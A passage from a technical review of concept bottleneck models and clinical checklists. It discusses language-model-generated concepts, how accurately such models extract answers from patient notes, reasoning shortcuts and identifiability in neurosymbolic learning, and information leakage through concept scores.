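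The questions performed worse than word counts on every task, though twelve questions are much easier to review than 30,000 words. The x-ray comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because software had created the x-ray labels from the same reports. Those reports often state the finding outright, so word counts and BERT could recover the label directly from the text.

A checklist needs yes-or-no answers, but using them instead of the concept scores lowered performance on the mortality task by 0.087. Some of this drop may come from losing useful information about uncertainty, since scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both become yes. Some may come from removing leakage, which is information about mortality that the scores carry beyond the concepts themselves.

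The questions made some errors easier to find. A type of coronary artery disease had one of the largest weights in the readmission model that used Flan-T5's answers, but not in the model that used recorded codes. McInerney and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 answered the question about this disease badly. In another case, a model predicted fluid in the lungs although the label was negative. The radiologist checked the answers and the report, and concluded that the label was wrong.

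A correct answer can also affect a prediction in a surprising way. One question asked about a dark area at the top of the lung, a sign of air around the lung. Such air can cause part of the lung to collapse, yet a yes answer lowered the predicted chance of a collapse. McInerney and colleagues suggest that radiologists who find something this urgent often don't report the collapse as well. Concepts from text describe what someone wrote about a patient, which may leave out part of the patient's condition.

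### Letting a language model propose the questions

Experts had to write or choose CHiLL's questions. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, handed this step to GPT-4. Their text bottleneck model starts with no concepts and goes through 30 rounds:

1. The software picks training texts that the current model gets wrong, although their answers to the existing questions are similar.
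2. GPT-4 reads these texts and the list of existing concepts, and proposes a new one. A second prompt repairs problems such as an ambiguous question.
3. GPT-4 answers the question for the training texts, and the software retrains a linear head.
4. The concept stays only if it improves the predictions by a set amount on a sample of training texts.

For example, a three-star restaurant review praises the food and atmosphere but complains about a limited menu, while a five-star review praises the food, atmosphere and menu. Concepts for only food and atmosphere can't distinguish the two reviews, so GPT-4 might propose "menu variety".

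Each concept comes with a guide to the possible answers. For "build quality" in product reviews, "sturdy" counts as positive (+1), "flimsy" as negative (−1), and an unclear or missing mention as 0. A binary concept would have to merge −1 and 0, so "the patient denies smoking" and a note that never mentions smoking would both be recorded as "no".

Ludan and colleagues tested their method on 12 datasets of reviews, news, patents and other texts, but no patient notes. They usually had 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. On three tasks that involved judging a text's tone, their method averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for GPT-3.5 trained on the task. On six other classification tasks, it averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3%. The gap was largest in detecting fake news. Ludan and colleagues think the concepts in that task depend on one another too much for a weighted sum to capture.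 For instance, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

Three of the researchers also judged the concepts and found that, on average, 25% repeated another concept and 15% restated the task label as a question. The test in step 4 doesn't remove these restated labels, because they usually improve the predictions.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. *ClinStructor* (2025) criticises its repeated training and instead extracts all the features from clinical notes in one step. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) also saves model calls, by searching for questions more selectively. Its method, BC-LLM, keeps a fixed number of questions and tries to replace them one at a time.

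First, a language model extracts key phrases from every note, such as "chronic kidney disease". In each step, the software removes one question and randomly splits the training notes in two. In one half, it finds the key phrases that best predict the outcome in addition to the remaining questions. The language model sees these phrases and proposes replacements, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?", and then answers them for every note. The other half decides whether a replacement stays. In the simplest version, with a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

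min(1, P(held-out outcomes with the new question) / P(held-out outcomes with the old question)).

A new question always replaces the old one if it makes the held-out outcomes more probable. Small differences matter because the probabilities for all the patients are multiplied together. If a new question makes each of 500 outcomes 1% less probable, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the question is almost never accepted.

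The language model uses one part of the notes to propose questions, and the accept-or-reject step tests them on the rest. Without any data, the model would propose many irrelevant questions, but if it had all the notes, none would be left to test its proposals and reject bad ones. The accept-or-reject step still sometimes accepts a slightly worse question, which allows the search to explore alternatives.

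With 1,000 patients, four questions and five rounds, BC-LLM needs about 20,000 model calls to get the answers, because each call covers all the candidates for a slot. Answering 370 fixed questions one at a time for the same patients would take 370,000 calls.

Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, the search settles on the questions for which the language model's answers best predict the outcome. The proof doesn't guarantee that those answers are correct. If the model answered yes to a question about smoking whenever a note mentioned lung disease, the question might predict readmission well and stay in the list, even though its answers tracked mentions of lung disease rather than smoking.

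Feng and colleagues tested whether BC-LLM could find known concepts in real notes from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They generated artificial outcomes from five questions about alcohol, smoking, drugs, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five correct questions. Several versions of the smoking question remained in the results because their answers were almost identical.

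They then added four questions about clinical notes to a hospital's existing model for readmission after heart failure. On 500 test patients, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The 95% confidence interval was 0.58 to 0.70, which includes the original 0.60, so the improvement could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated how predictive the concepts seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and the other methods' concepts averaged 2.1 or less. These ratings don't measure whether the language model answered the questions correctly for individual patients.

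BC-LLM produces many sets of questions and averages their predictions. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sets and "complex medical history" in 59%. A hospital that wanted one printed checklist would have to choose a single set and give up the averaging. If that set included "complex medical history", the hospital would also have to define "complex".

### How often the answers are right

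Recent studies that compared language models' answers with those of people who read the same records found that the models do well on many factual questions. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best of 14 models correctly answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about breast cancer patients. A rule that searched for matching text was correct on 45.4%, so a list of words can miss much of a clinical concept's meaning.

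A model's accuracy depends heavily on the type of question. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) compared a model with trained staff who extract data from records for medical registries. Two people answered each question and agreed about 98% of the time before settling their differences. The model's accuracy averaged 96.1% on questions about whether a medication or event was present, but 62.0% on questions about when an event happened. The answer to a question like "Did the patient have surgery in the past month?" depends on both whether the event happened and when.

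If errors were independent, a six-question checklist with 96.1% accuracy on each question would have every answer right for 79% of patients. At 62.0% accuracy, that share would fall to 6%, though many of the errors would not change the prediction.

Questions that require interpretation are also harder. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), models scored 0.91 on whether reports mentioned a brain infarct (tissue killed by a lack of blood), and human readers scored 0.88 against each other. On why a doctor had requested a tissue examination, the models scored 0.48 and the human readers 0.83.

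Overall accuracy can hide many errors when most answers are no. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a model labelled 303 admission notes for about 400 possible signs and symptoms each. It agreed with a physician on 99.3% of the labels, but it found only 69.7% of the signs the physician had marked, and the physician had not marked about a third of the signs it reported. A second physician agreed with the first only slightly better than the model did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73 for the second physician and 0.69 for the model. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the notes or the definitions of the signs.

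Smaller language models may answer yes too often. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' answers with a review of the records of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. The smallest model found 97% of the conditions on average, but only 40% of its yes answers were correct. A checklist that used such answers would have too many ticks, and a T chosen for one language model might not suit another.

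Human answers contain errors too. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a manual review of radiation oncology notes found that about 7.5% of the routinely recorded values were inaccurate. Better reference answers take a lot of work to produce. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), two readers labelled 380 notes for 29 conditions, or about 11,000 yes-or-no judgements.

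Sometimes a clinical note doesn't clearly answer the question. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), a clinician and several models answered 46 questions about hospital discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The models often gave a definite answer where the clinician had chosen "unclear", and sometimes did the reverse. Two strong models also tended to disagree on the cases the clinician found unclear. Developers could therefore run two models and have a person review the notes on which they disagree. If they use only one model and allow only yes or no, the checklist's total won't reflect this uncertainty.

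### Questions that ask for the outcome

A concept can also be so close to the outcome that the language model makes most of the prediction by answering the question. McInerney and colleagues give the example of asking "Is the patient at risk of death?" in a model that predicts death. The answer will probably be useful, but the checklist no longer explains the prediction. Their results suggest this effect could be strong. Asking Flan-T5 directly about death scored 0.816, slightly more than the 0.806 from combining its answers to all twelve questions. Adding the questions about chronic and life-threatening illness had raised the combined score from 0.752 to 0.806, and "Is the condition life-threatening?" is close to asking for the outcome.

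The same thing can happen less visibly with a vague question. "Does the patient have a complex medical history?" has no fixed criteria, so a model may answer yes for any patient whose note sounds serious. Leaving the outcome out of the prompt helps only partly, since a note that discusses end-of-life care still strongly suggests the outcome. McInerney and colleagues recommend questions that differ from the outcome and can be verified by a person in the record, such as whether the heart is enlarged.

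Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of crowd workers, and their results support the advice about verification. The median agreement across concepts was 89% for restaurant reviews but 55% for fake news, partly because of concepts such as "fact checking", for which GPT-4 judged, without access to any outside source, whether claims could be verified.

Their system also prompts GPT-4 to quote the passage that supports each answer. In the invented hospital note, a quotation from the plan would show a nurse the outdated line about oxygen. Quotations are less useful for checking a "no", which often means that the note never mentions the subject, because someone has to read the whole note to confirm that.

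## Why correct predictions do not fix what a concept means

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that predicts readmission from a patient's whole record and is right 80% of the time. A developer wants a checklist instead, with six concepts and T = 3, and trains six extractors using only the task label. Each extractor receives the whole record. Nothing then stops all six from learning the same thing, which is the network's own prediction:

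| Patient | Network's prediction | Concepts 1 to 6 | Ticks | Checklist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | readmission | all true | 6 | yes |
| B | no readmission | all false | 0 | no |

The count is always 6 or 0, so the checklist is also right 80% of the time, whatever T is. But a nurse can't check any of its items against the record. If she removes one tick that she doubts, the count falls from 6 to 5 and the answer is still yes. She would have to remove four ticks to change the answer.

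ProbChecklist's training objective doesn't penalise this. If the network gives readmission a probability of 0.7, six concepts that each score about 0.52 also give a probability of 0.7 that at least three are true. The copies can match any other probability too, and with τ at about 0.42 the hard checklist always makes the same prediction as the network. If the network is the best possible predictor from these records, no checklist can have a lower loss than the one made of copies.

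### When each extractor receives only one input

For images and time series, Makhija and colleagues gave each extractor a single image or vital sign, so an extractor can't copy the outcome unless that input alone determines it. In the four-digit test, even the most informative image, the third, doesn't determine the label. If all digits are equally common, the label is positive in 45% of cases when that image satisfies its rule and in 10% when it does not.

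With one concept per image and T = 3, perfect predictions would force the concepts to be the right ones. When exactly two of the last three rules hold, the label is positive if the first digit is even and negative if it is odd, so the first concept must differ between even and odd digits. Since a true concept can only raise the count, the first concept must be true for even digits. The same argument applies to the other three images. But it holds only for perfect predictions, and ProbChecklist made many errors in this setting.

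With four concepts per image and T = 9, even perfect predictions do not determine what the concepts mean. Suppose the extractor ticks any three or four concepts for an image that satisfies its rule and none for an image that doesn't. Three satisfied rules then give at least nine ticks and two give at most eight, so every answer is correct. For the first image, the extractor could tick concepts 1, 2 and 3 for a 0, concepts 2, 3 and 4 for a 2, and all four for a 4. Concept 1 would then be true for 0 and 4 but not for 2, which no one would think of as a concept. Across the four images, 17 digits satisfy a rule, and each can have any of five tick patterns, so more than 5¹⁷ (about 760 billion) sets of concepts give perfect predictions.

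Separate inputs also don't prevent copying when one input nearly determines the outcome. If almost every patient with a very low coma score dies, a concept computed from the coma score alone can amount to a prediction of death.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The copied checklist is an extreme case of a reasoning shortcut, in which a model predicts the task label correctly from concepts with the wrong meaning. The term comes from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines a shortcut by two conditions. The model fits the training labels as well as any model of its kind could, and yet

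p(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X),

where X is the input, C stands for the learned concepts and G for the true ones.

A standard example is the digit-parity task, which Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, use throughout. The input is two images of handwritten digits, and the label records whether their sum is odd. The concepts should be the two digits. But suppose the extractor outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one:

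| Images | Correct concepts | Sum | Shortcut concepts | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 4 | 7, 4 | 11 | 1, 0 | 1 | odd |
| 8 and 6 | 8, 6 | 14 | 0, 0 | 0 | even |
| 3 and 9 | 3, 9 | 12 | 1, 1 | 2 | even |

The label is correct for every possible pair, so more or cleaner data would not expose the error. A person reading the concepts would find the picture of an 8 described as a 0.

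Shortcuts do no harm if people need only the labels and the task never changes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the harm they can do when the task changes. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, which is a checklist with M = 2 and T = 1. An extractor that confuses pedestrians with red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should. If engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on in an emergency when there are pedestrians in the road.

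The rule partly determines whether a task permits shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of yes-or-no concepts. If the label is 2c₁ + c₂, each of the four combinations has its own label, so correct labels require correct concepts. If the label is "c₁ or c₂", three combinations share the label yes, and the model can confuse them and still predict the correct label. A checklist has the same problem on a larger scale. With six concepts and T = 3, 42 of the 64 combinations give a yes and 22 give a no.

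Even if a rule gives several combinations of concepts the same label, correct predictions can still determine what the concepts mean when the same extractor processes each input separately. In digit addition, for example, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both make 9, but a pair of fives must add up to 10, so the extractor has to output 5 for a five, and likewise for every other digit. This works only if the training data contain such pairs. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An extractor that outputs 3 for a four, 6 for a five, 1 for a three and 4 for a two gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the data leaves only the correct digit values.

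Training the same concepts to predict several outcomes also narrows what they could mean, but it can still leave shortcuts. With the products (20 and 6) as a second label for the two original sums, an extractor that exchanges 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both the sums and the products right. Marconato and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that adding the products rules out every shortcut.

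### When the head is learned too

So far the rule has been fixed. Many models learn the rule together with the concepts, so errors in the two can cancel out and leave the predictions correct. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut.

In their example, the training data for the parity task contain pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs with the odd digit first, but none with the even digit first. A model can then learn a concept that is 0 for even digits and 1 for odd digits, and a head that subtracts the second digit's value from the first's. This gives 0 (even) for two digits of the same kind and 1 (odd) for a pair such as 7 and 4, so every training prediction is correct. But for 4 and 7 it gives −1 instead of 1.

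Bortolotti and colleagues report that with digits from 0 to 4, the parity task has 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the head is learned. Their detailed counts suggest that these figures are for four digits, 0 to 3. For the five digits from 0 to 4, the counts are about 370 and 116 million. The figure of 64 can be checked by hand. Each of the two even digits can become either even digit, and each odd digit either odd digit, which gives 2⁴ = 16 readings. Mapping even digits to odd ones and odd digits to even ones also preserves the parity of the sum, which adds another 16. The two concepts can also be swapped, which doubles the total to 64. One of these is the correct reading, which leaves 63 shortcuts.

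The larger figures make the problem look worse than it is. Most of the 100,000 joint shortcuts differ only in how the head treats combinations of concepts that the extractor never produces. When Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts that differ only in this way as one, about 127 remained for four digits, twice as many as with a fixed rule. But the gap widens with more digits. For eight digits, there are about 262,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million with a learned head.

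A checklist's head has little room for error because T is the only thing to choose. The head can't learn to subtract, for example. Almost all the model's flexibility is in how it learns the concepts.

### When correct labels are enough

To say when a model has avoided all these errors, Bortolotti and colleagues define what it means for a model to have the intended semantics. Let g be the list of true concepts for an input, such as the two digits. The function α describes which learned concepts the extractor outputs for g, β is the learned head, and β* is the true rule. The model has the intended semantics if

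α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here P changes the order of the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept without merging any. So every learned concept must match exactly one true concept, apart from its position and the names of its values. The head must undo these changes before applying the true rule. A model that outputs 3 for every seven and 7 for every three qualifies if its head swaps them back. For a yes-or-no concept, the only renaming is to swap yes and no. The copied checklist doesn't qualify, because six identical concepts can't match six different ones.

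The definition allows concepts to be unnamed, so someone still has to identify what each one represents. But if the definition holds, each concept matches its meaning exactly, and people can find the match using a limited set of annotated examples.

The identifiability theorem gives a condition under which correct labels guarantee the intended semantics. It has three assumptions:

1. The input determines the true concepts, so g = f*(x) for some function f*.
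2. The true concepts determine the label, so y = β*(g), with no randomness.
3. The head gains nothing from hedging. If two combinations of concepts lead to different labels, dividing the probability between them makes the head less confident than its more confident answer to either one alone.

In symbols, the third assumption requires that for any combinations c and c′ with different predicted labels, and any λ between 0 and 1,

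max_y ω(λ·1_c + (1 − λ)·1_c′)_y < max(max_y ω(1_c)_y, max_y ω(1_c′)_y),

where ω is the head applied to probabilities, 1_c means that combination c is certain, and the subscript y picks out the probability of label y. Bortolotti and colleagues print this with ≤ but use the strict version in their proof.

They then count the joint shortcuts that always give the same output for the same true concepts:

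number of shortcuts = (pairs α, β with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the data) − (pairs with the intended semantics).

The theorem states that if this number is zero, every model that meets the third assumption and fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. The result also holds for models that mix several readings at random, even though the count excludes them.

In outline, the proof concerns a model that mixes a correct reading with another one. Since there are no shortcuts, the other reading gives the wrong label for at least one g in the data. If the extractor switches between the two readings from image to image, some labels are wrong. If it spreads probability over both for the same image, the head is less than certain, by the third assumption. Either way, the model fits the labels less well than the correct reading alone.

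Bortolotti and colleagues show that heads based on probabilistic logic meet the third assumption, and ProbChecklist's head is of this type. The first two assumptions are much harder to meet in medicine. A blurred x-ray may not show whether there is a bone spur, and two patients with the same findings may have different outcomes.

### Digits and generated scenes

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several models on three tasks. The first, adding two digits, served as a check because it has no shortcuts when the model processes the digits separately. The second, the parity task, has many shortcuts. The third uses Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes whose objects each have a shape, a colour, a material and a size. A rule sorts the scenes into three classes, one of which requires a large cube and a large cylinder.

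The models received no concept labels. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers matched the learned values to the true ones as favourably as possible, so a model lost nothing for using different names. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Addition: label | Addition: concepts | Parity: label | Parity: concepts | Clevr: label | Clevr: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
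| DeepProbLog, true rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Same kind of logic, rule learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | – | – |

On the addition task, most models learned the digits almost perfectly from the sums alone. On the other two tasks, label scores were just as high, but no model's concept score reached 0.5. Giving a model the true rule was also not enough to make it learn the intended concepts.

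Bortolotti and colleagues also measured collapse, the share of concept values that a model never uses. On parity, Deep Symbolic Learning and the logic model with a learned rule both had a collapse of 0.80, so they used only two of the ten values. The even-or-odd shortcut would produce this result. The researchers attribute the collapse to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions first. The self-explaining network had almost no collapse but a concept score of only 0.49. If it had only renamed the digits, it would have scored close to 1, so the network must have mixed up images of different digits.

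A second experiment tested the subtraction shortcut. The researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on parity without any pairs in which the even digit came first, then tested it on exactly those pairs. Some versions also received the correct digits (concept labels) or direct training of the head on true digits and their correct labels (rule supervision):

| Supervision | Label F1, familiar order | Label F1, unseen order |
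|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing. The sum of an even and an odd digit is always odd, so the model must have answered "even" nearly every time, as a head that subtracts would. Concept labels alone helped only partly because they fix what the extractor outputs but not how the head combines digits in an order it has never received. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rule scored only 0.69 when given the true digits in the unseen order, and its score varied widely between runs.

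The researchers then tried three common remedies that need no concept labels. The first is a reconstruction penalty, for which the model also outputs a few values for handwriting style. The second is an entropy penalty, which favours using all the concept values equally often. The third is contrastive learning, which trains the model to give the same concepts to altered versions of one image, such as a cropped and a blurred copy, and different concepts to different images. BotCL's contrastive loss instead compares images by their class.

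On parity, none of the three remedies improved the concepts or the learned rule, even in combination. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, so the models merged fewer digits, but the concepts were no closer to the true ones. All three remedies mainly discourage merging, and a model can avoid merging digits without identifying them correctly. Even if the parity rule is fixed, an extractor can shuffle the five even digits among themselves and the five odd digits among themselves, and it can also swap the two groups. This gives 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800 ways to read the digits that merge none of them and predict every label correctly, but only one is right.

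### Detecting shortcuts

Accuracy can't reveal shortcuts, but if the true concepts and the rule are known, a program can count the shortcuts before any training. Marconato and colleagues describe one such program, countrss. It represents each possible reading as a table of zeros and ones that shows which learned value stands for which true value, and estimates how many tables are compatible with all the labels. Developers can use this estimate to judge how ambiguous a task is.

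*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a program that checks whether the rules permit only one reading of the concepts. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are changes to the concepts that leave the rules satisfied. A checklist has many symmetries because every tick counts the same. If six extractors all receive the whole input, the six concepts can be assigned to them in 720 ways without changing any answer. The order doesn't matter while the concepts are unnamed, but a developer who has decided in advance that concept 2 is "chronic pain" can't rely on training to make the second extractor learn it.

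When nobody knows the true concepts, developers can train several models to high accuracy and compare the concepts they learned. If these differ by more than their order and names, the labels did not determine them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels did determine them, since training may favour the same simple shortcut every time. For example, several models trained to predict parity could all learn the concepts "even" and "odd".

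### Showing uncertainty about a concept

Some researchers accept that shortcuts will remain and try to lower the model's confidence in the concepts those shortcuts affect. Marconato and colleagues call such a model shortcut-aware. In the driving example, it would assign high confidence to green lights, which can't be confused with anything else, but low confidence when distinguishing pedestrians from red lights.

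Most models can't express uncertainty about which concept is true, because they treat the concepts as independent for a given input. Suppose the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the labels leave open which of the two concepts should be true. A shortcut-aware model would give a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only", so it would predict with certainty that the car stops. With independent concepts, the closest option is a score of 0.5 for each. The probability that at least one is true is then only 0.75, so the loss rises from 0 to 0.29. Training therefore pushes the model to pick one reading and be confident in it, even if it is wrong. ProbChecklist makes the same independence assumption, so its confident scores don't show that its concepts have the right meaning.

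BEARS, a 2024 method, trains an ensemble of extractors that must all predict the labels correctly. Its loss rewards them for using different concepts. One extractor might confuse pedestrians with red lights, and another might do the reverse. The ensemble's average is uncertain only about the concepts on which the extractors differ. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten extractors are enough. They also describe NeSyDM, which trains a single model that starts with every concept blank and fills them in step by step, so that later concepts can depend on earlier ones. In experiments, NeSyDM's confidence matched how often it was right at least as closely as that of BEARS did.

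Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get a similar result without training anything new. They take the changes to the concepts that leave every label the same and average the model's probabilities over all of them:

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) · Σ p(g⁻¹ · c | x),

where G is now the set of such changes, |G| is their number, and the sum runs over each change g in G. If a driving model gives 0.9 to "red light only" and 0.1 to "pedestrian only", averaging over the swap gives 0.5 to each. The probability of stopping stays the same. On digit tasks, the averaged model was better calibrated than an ensemble. But the method needs the rule in advance to work out the changes, and it is exact only if the data have the same symmetry.

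None of these methods shows which reading is right, but developers can use them to find where concept labels would help most. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people about the most uncertain concepts reduces the number of labels needed. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a handful of labelled examples as reference points for each concept. Training can also draw on a formal description of how concepts relate to one another. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses one to make some combinations more probable than others during training, without ruling any out.

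### From digits to patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from digits and generated scenes, where researchers know the true concepts and the rule. Marconato and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Their most realistic example is a set of dashcam images. Labelled concepts and reference examples removed all shortcuts on several artificial tasks, but none of the four strategies tested on the dashcam images did so.

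The addition results show that labels can be enough when they are informative. The parity task may exaggerate the problem, because its rule ignores almost everything about a digit, but clinical labels resemble parity more than addition. The sum of two digits has 19 possible values, while readmission or death is a single yes or no that has to determine the meaning of every item on a checklist. Hospital records also lack many combinations of findings, as the training data in the order experiment lacked pairs with the even digit first. If two findings nearly always occur together, the labels do little to help a model distinguish them.

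The theory also can't be used to certify a clinical model. Its counts can't be computed without a known rule or a list of true concepts, and ProbChecklist's sepsis predictions are far from the perfect fit that the arguments depend on. An imperfect fit doesn't make the concepts more reliable, since many sets of concepts may predict the outcome about equally well.

The two vasopressor models of Wu and colleagues were equally accurate but had only half their concepts in common, which suggests that this problem occurs in real patient data. A specialist could see the difference because the concepts combined named measurements. The difference would be much harder to notice if the concepts came from a neural network.

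## Hidden information in concept scores

A concept can have the right meaning for every patient and still give the head more information than people expect when the head receives the concept score and not just the yes or no.

Suppose an extractor learns the concept "chronic pain" from labelled hospital records. Half the patients have chronic pain, half live alone, and the two facts are unrelated. Patients return to hospital only if both are true, but "lives alone" is not on the concept list. Training on the concept label and the task label together could produce these scores:

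| Chronic pain | Lives alone | Score | Answer at τ = 0.5 | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.99 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | 0.71 | yes | no |
| no | yes | 0.29 | no | no |
| no | no | 0.01 | no | no |

The yes-or-no answer about pain is always correct, but a head that receives only this answer can be right for at most 75% of patients. A head that receives the score can be right for every patient by predicting readmission only when the score is above 0.85. A nurse who saw this perfect model with its single concept would wrongly conclude that readmission depends on pain alone.

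Training rewards such a code. Compared with scores of 0.99 for every patient with pain and 0.01 for everyone else, the code raises the average concept loss from 0.01 to 0.18 but can lower the task loss from 0.35 to almost zero. Giving the concept loss more weight reduces the code's advantage but does not rule out subtler codes. A code that used scores of 0.99 and 0.97 would raise the concept loss much less, and a head with large weights could still separate the two scores.

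Researchers described this problem, called leakage, soon after concept bottleneck models appeared. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that an extractor can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that learned concepts encode information beyond their definitions, and that the natural remedies do not fully work. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) pointed out that trust problems arise when these models use scores instead of yes-or-no concepts.

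### Measuring leakage

A yes-or-no fact carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. Four equally likely score levels carry two bits, so in the example the score holds twice as much information as the concept. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, on average. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it to define two forms of leakage, where Ĉᵢ is the learned representation of concept i, Cᵢ its true value and Y the task label:

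- task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), for another concept j

In the example, the true pain concept gives 0.31 bits of information about readmission and the pain score gives 0.81, so the task leakage is 0.5 bits. If "lives alone" were a second concept on the list, the pain score would give one bit of information about it, while the true pain concept would give none.

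Both definitions compare the score with a true concept. ProbChecklist's extractors learn from the task label alone, so there is nothing to compare their scores with until someone gives each concept a meaning and annotates examples. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much the scores ĉ add about the label y beyond the hard, yes-or-no concepts c:

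I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. If c is the extractor's own rounded answer, this needs no concept labels. But it then also counts honest doubt as leakage. An extractor may give a bone spur a score of 0.55 in a blurred x-ray and 0.99 in a sharp one, and this difference is only about the bone spur.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the excess information about the task label, averaged over concepts, for four designs. It was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers. A model using a probabilistic version of such lists had 0.108. An energy-based model, which scores how well inputs, concepts and labels fit together, had only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. A leakage score near zero therefore doesn't show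 that a model uses its concepts. The figures come from a single training run per design.

Another test is to compare a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, using small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Their eight concepts were broad categories such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A linear head given the true concepts was right 60% of the time, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The difference of about 31 percentage points must have come from something other than the eight categories.

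The researchers then replaced the model's concept scores with the true values, one after another. Its accuracy fell towards 60% because each replacement removed extra information that the score carried. This test detects leakage only if the leakage raises accuracy above the limit, which is the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts determine the label, the limit is 100% and the measured leakage is always zero.

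### What rounding removes

The most direct remedy is to give the head only a yes or no for each concept. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2022) observe that training the head on concept probabilities improves its label predictions but makes the concepts less accurate and harder to correct. They attribute this to the concept set, which may lack information the task requires, and the concept predictor, which may be too simple.

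In the readmission example, rounding at 0.5 reduces the score from two bits to one and lowers accuracy to 75%, the most that chronic pain alone allows. But if developers choose the cut-off τ to maximise accuracy on the task, they will set it between 0.71 and 0.99. The binary concept is then true only for patients who have chronic pain and live alone, although its name is still "chronic pain". Makhija and colleagues' advice to choose τ to suit the application allows this error. Developers with some concept labels could instead choose the τ that makes the binary concept best match those labels.

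Rounding also doesn't remove information spread over several concepts. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), hard concepts can still leak information through irrelevant items. For example, a list might include "wears glasses", which has no bearing on readmission, but omit "lives alone". If training puts little weight on the "wears glasses" labels, the extractor can answer yes for patients who live alone and so pass that fact to the head. A checklist with 16 yes-or-no items can pass on up to 16 bits. If the concepts have no labels at all, a single binary answer can stand for anything, including the outcome, which is how reasoning shortcuts arise.

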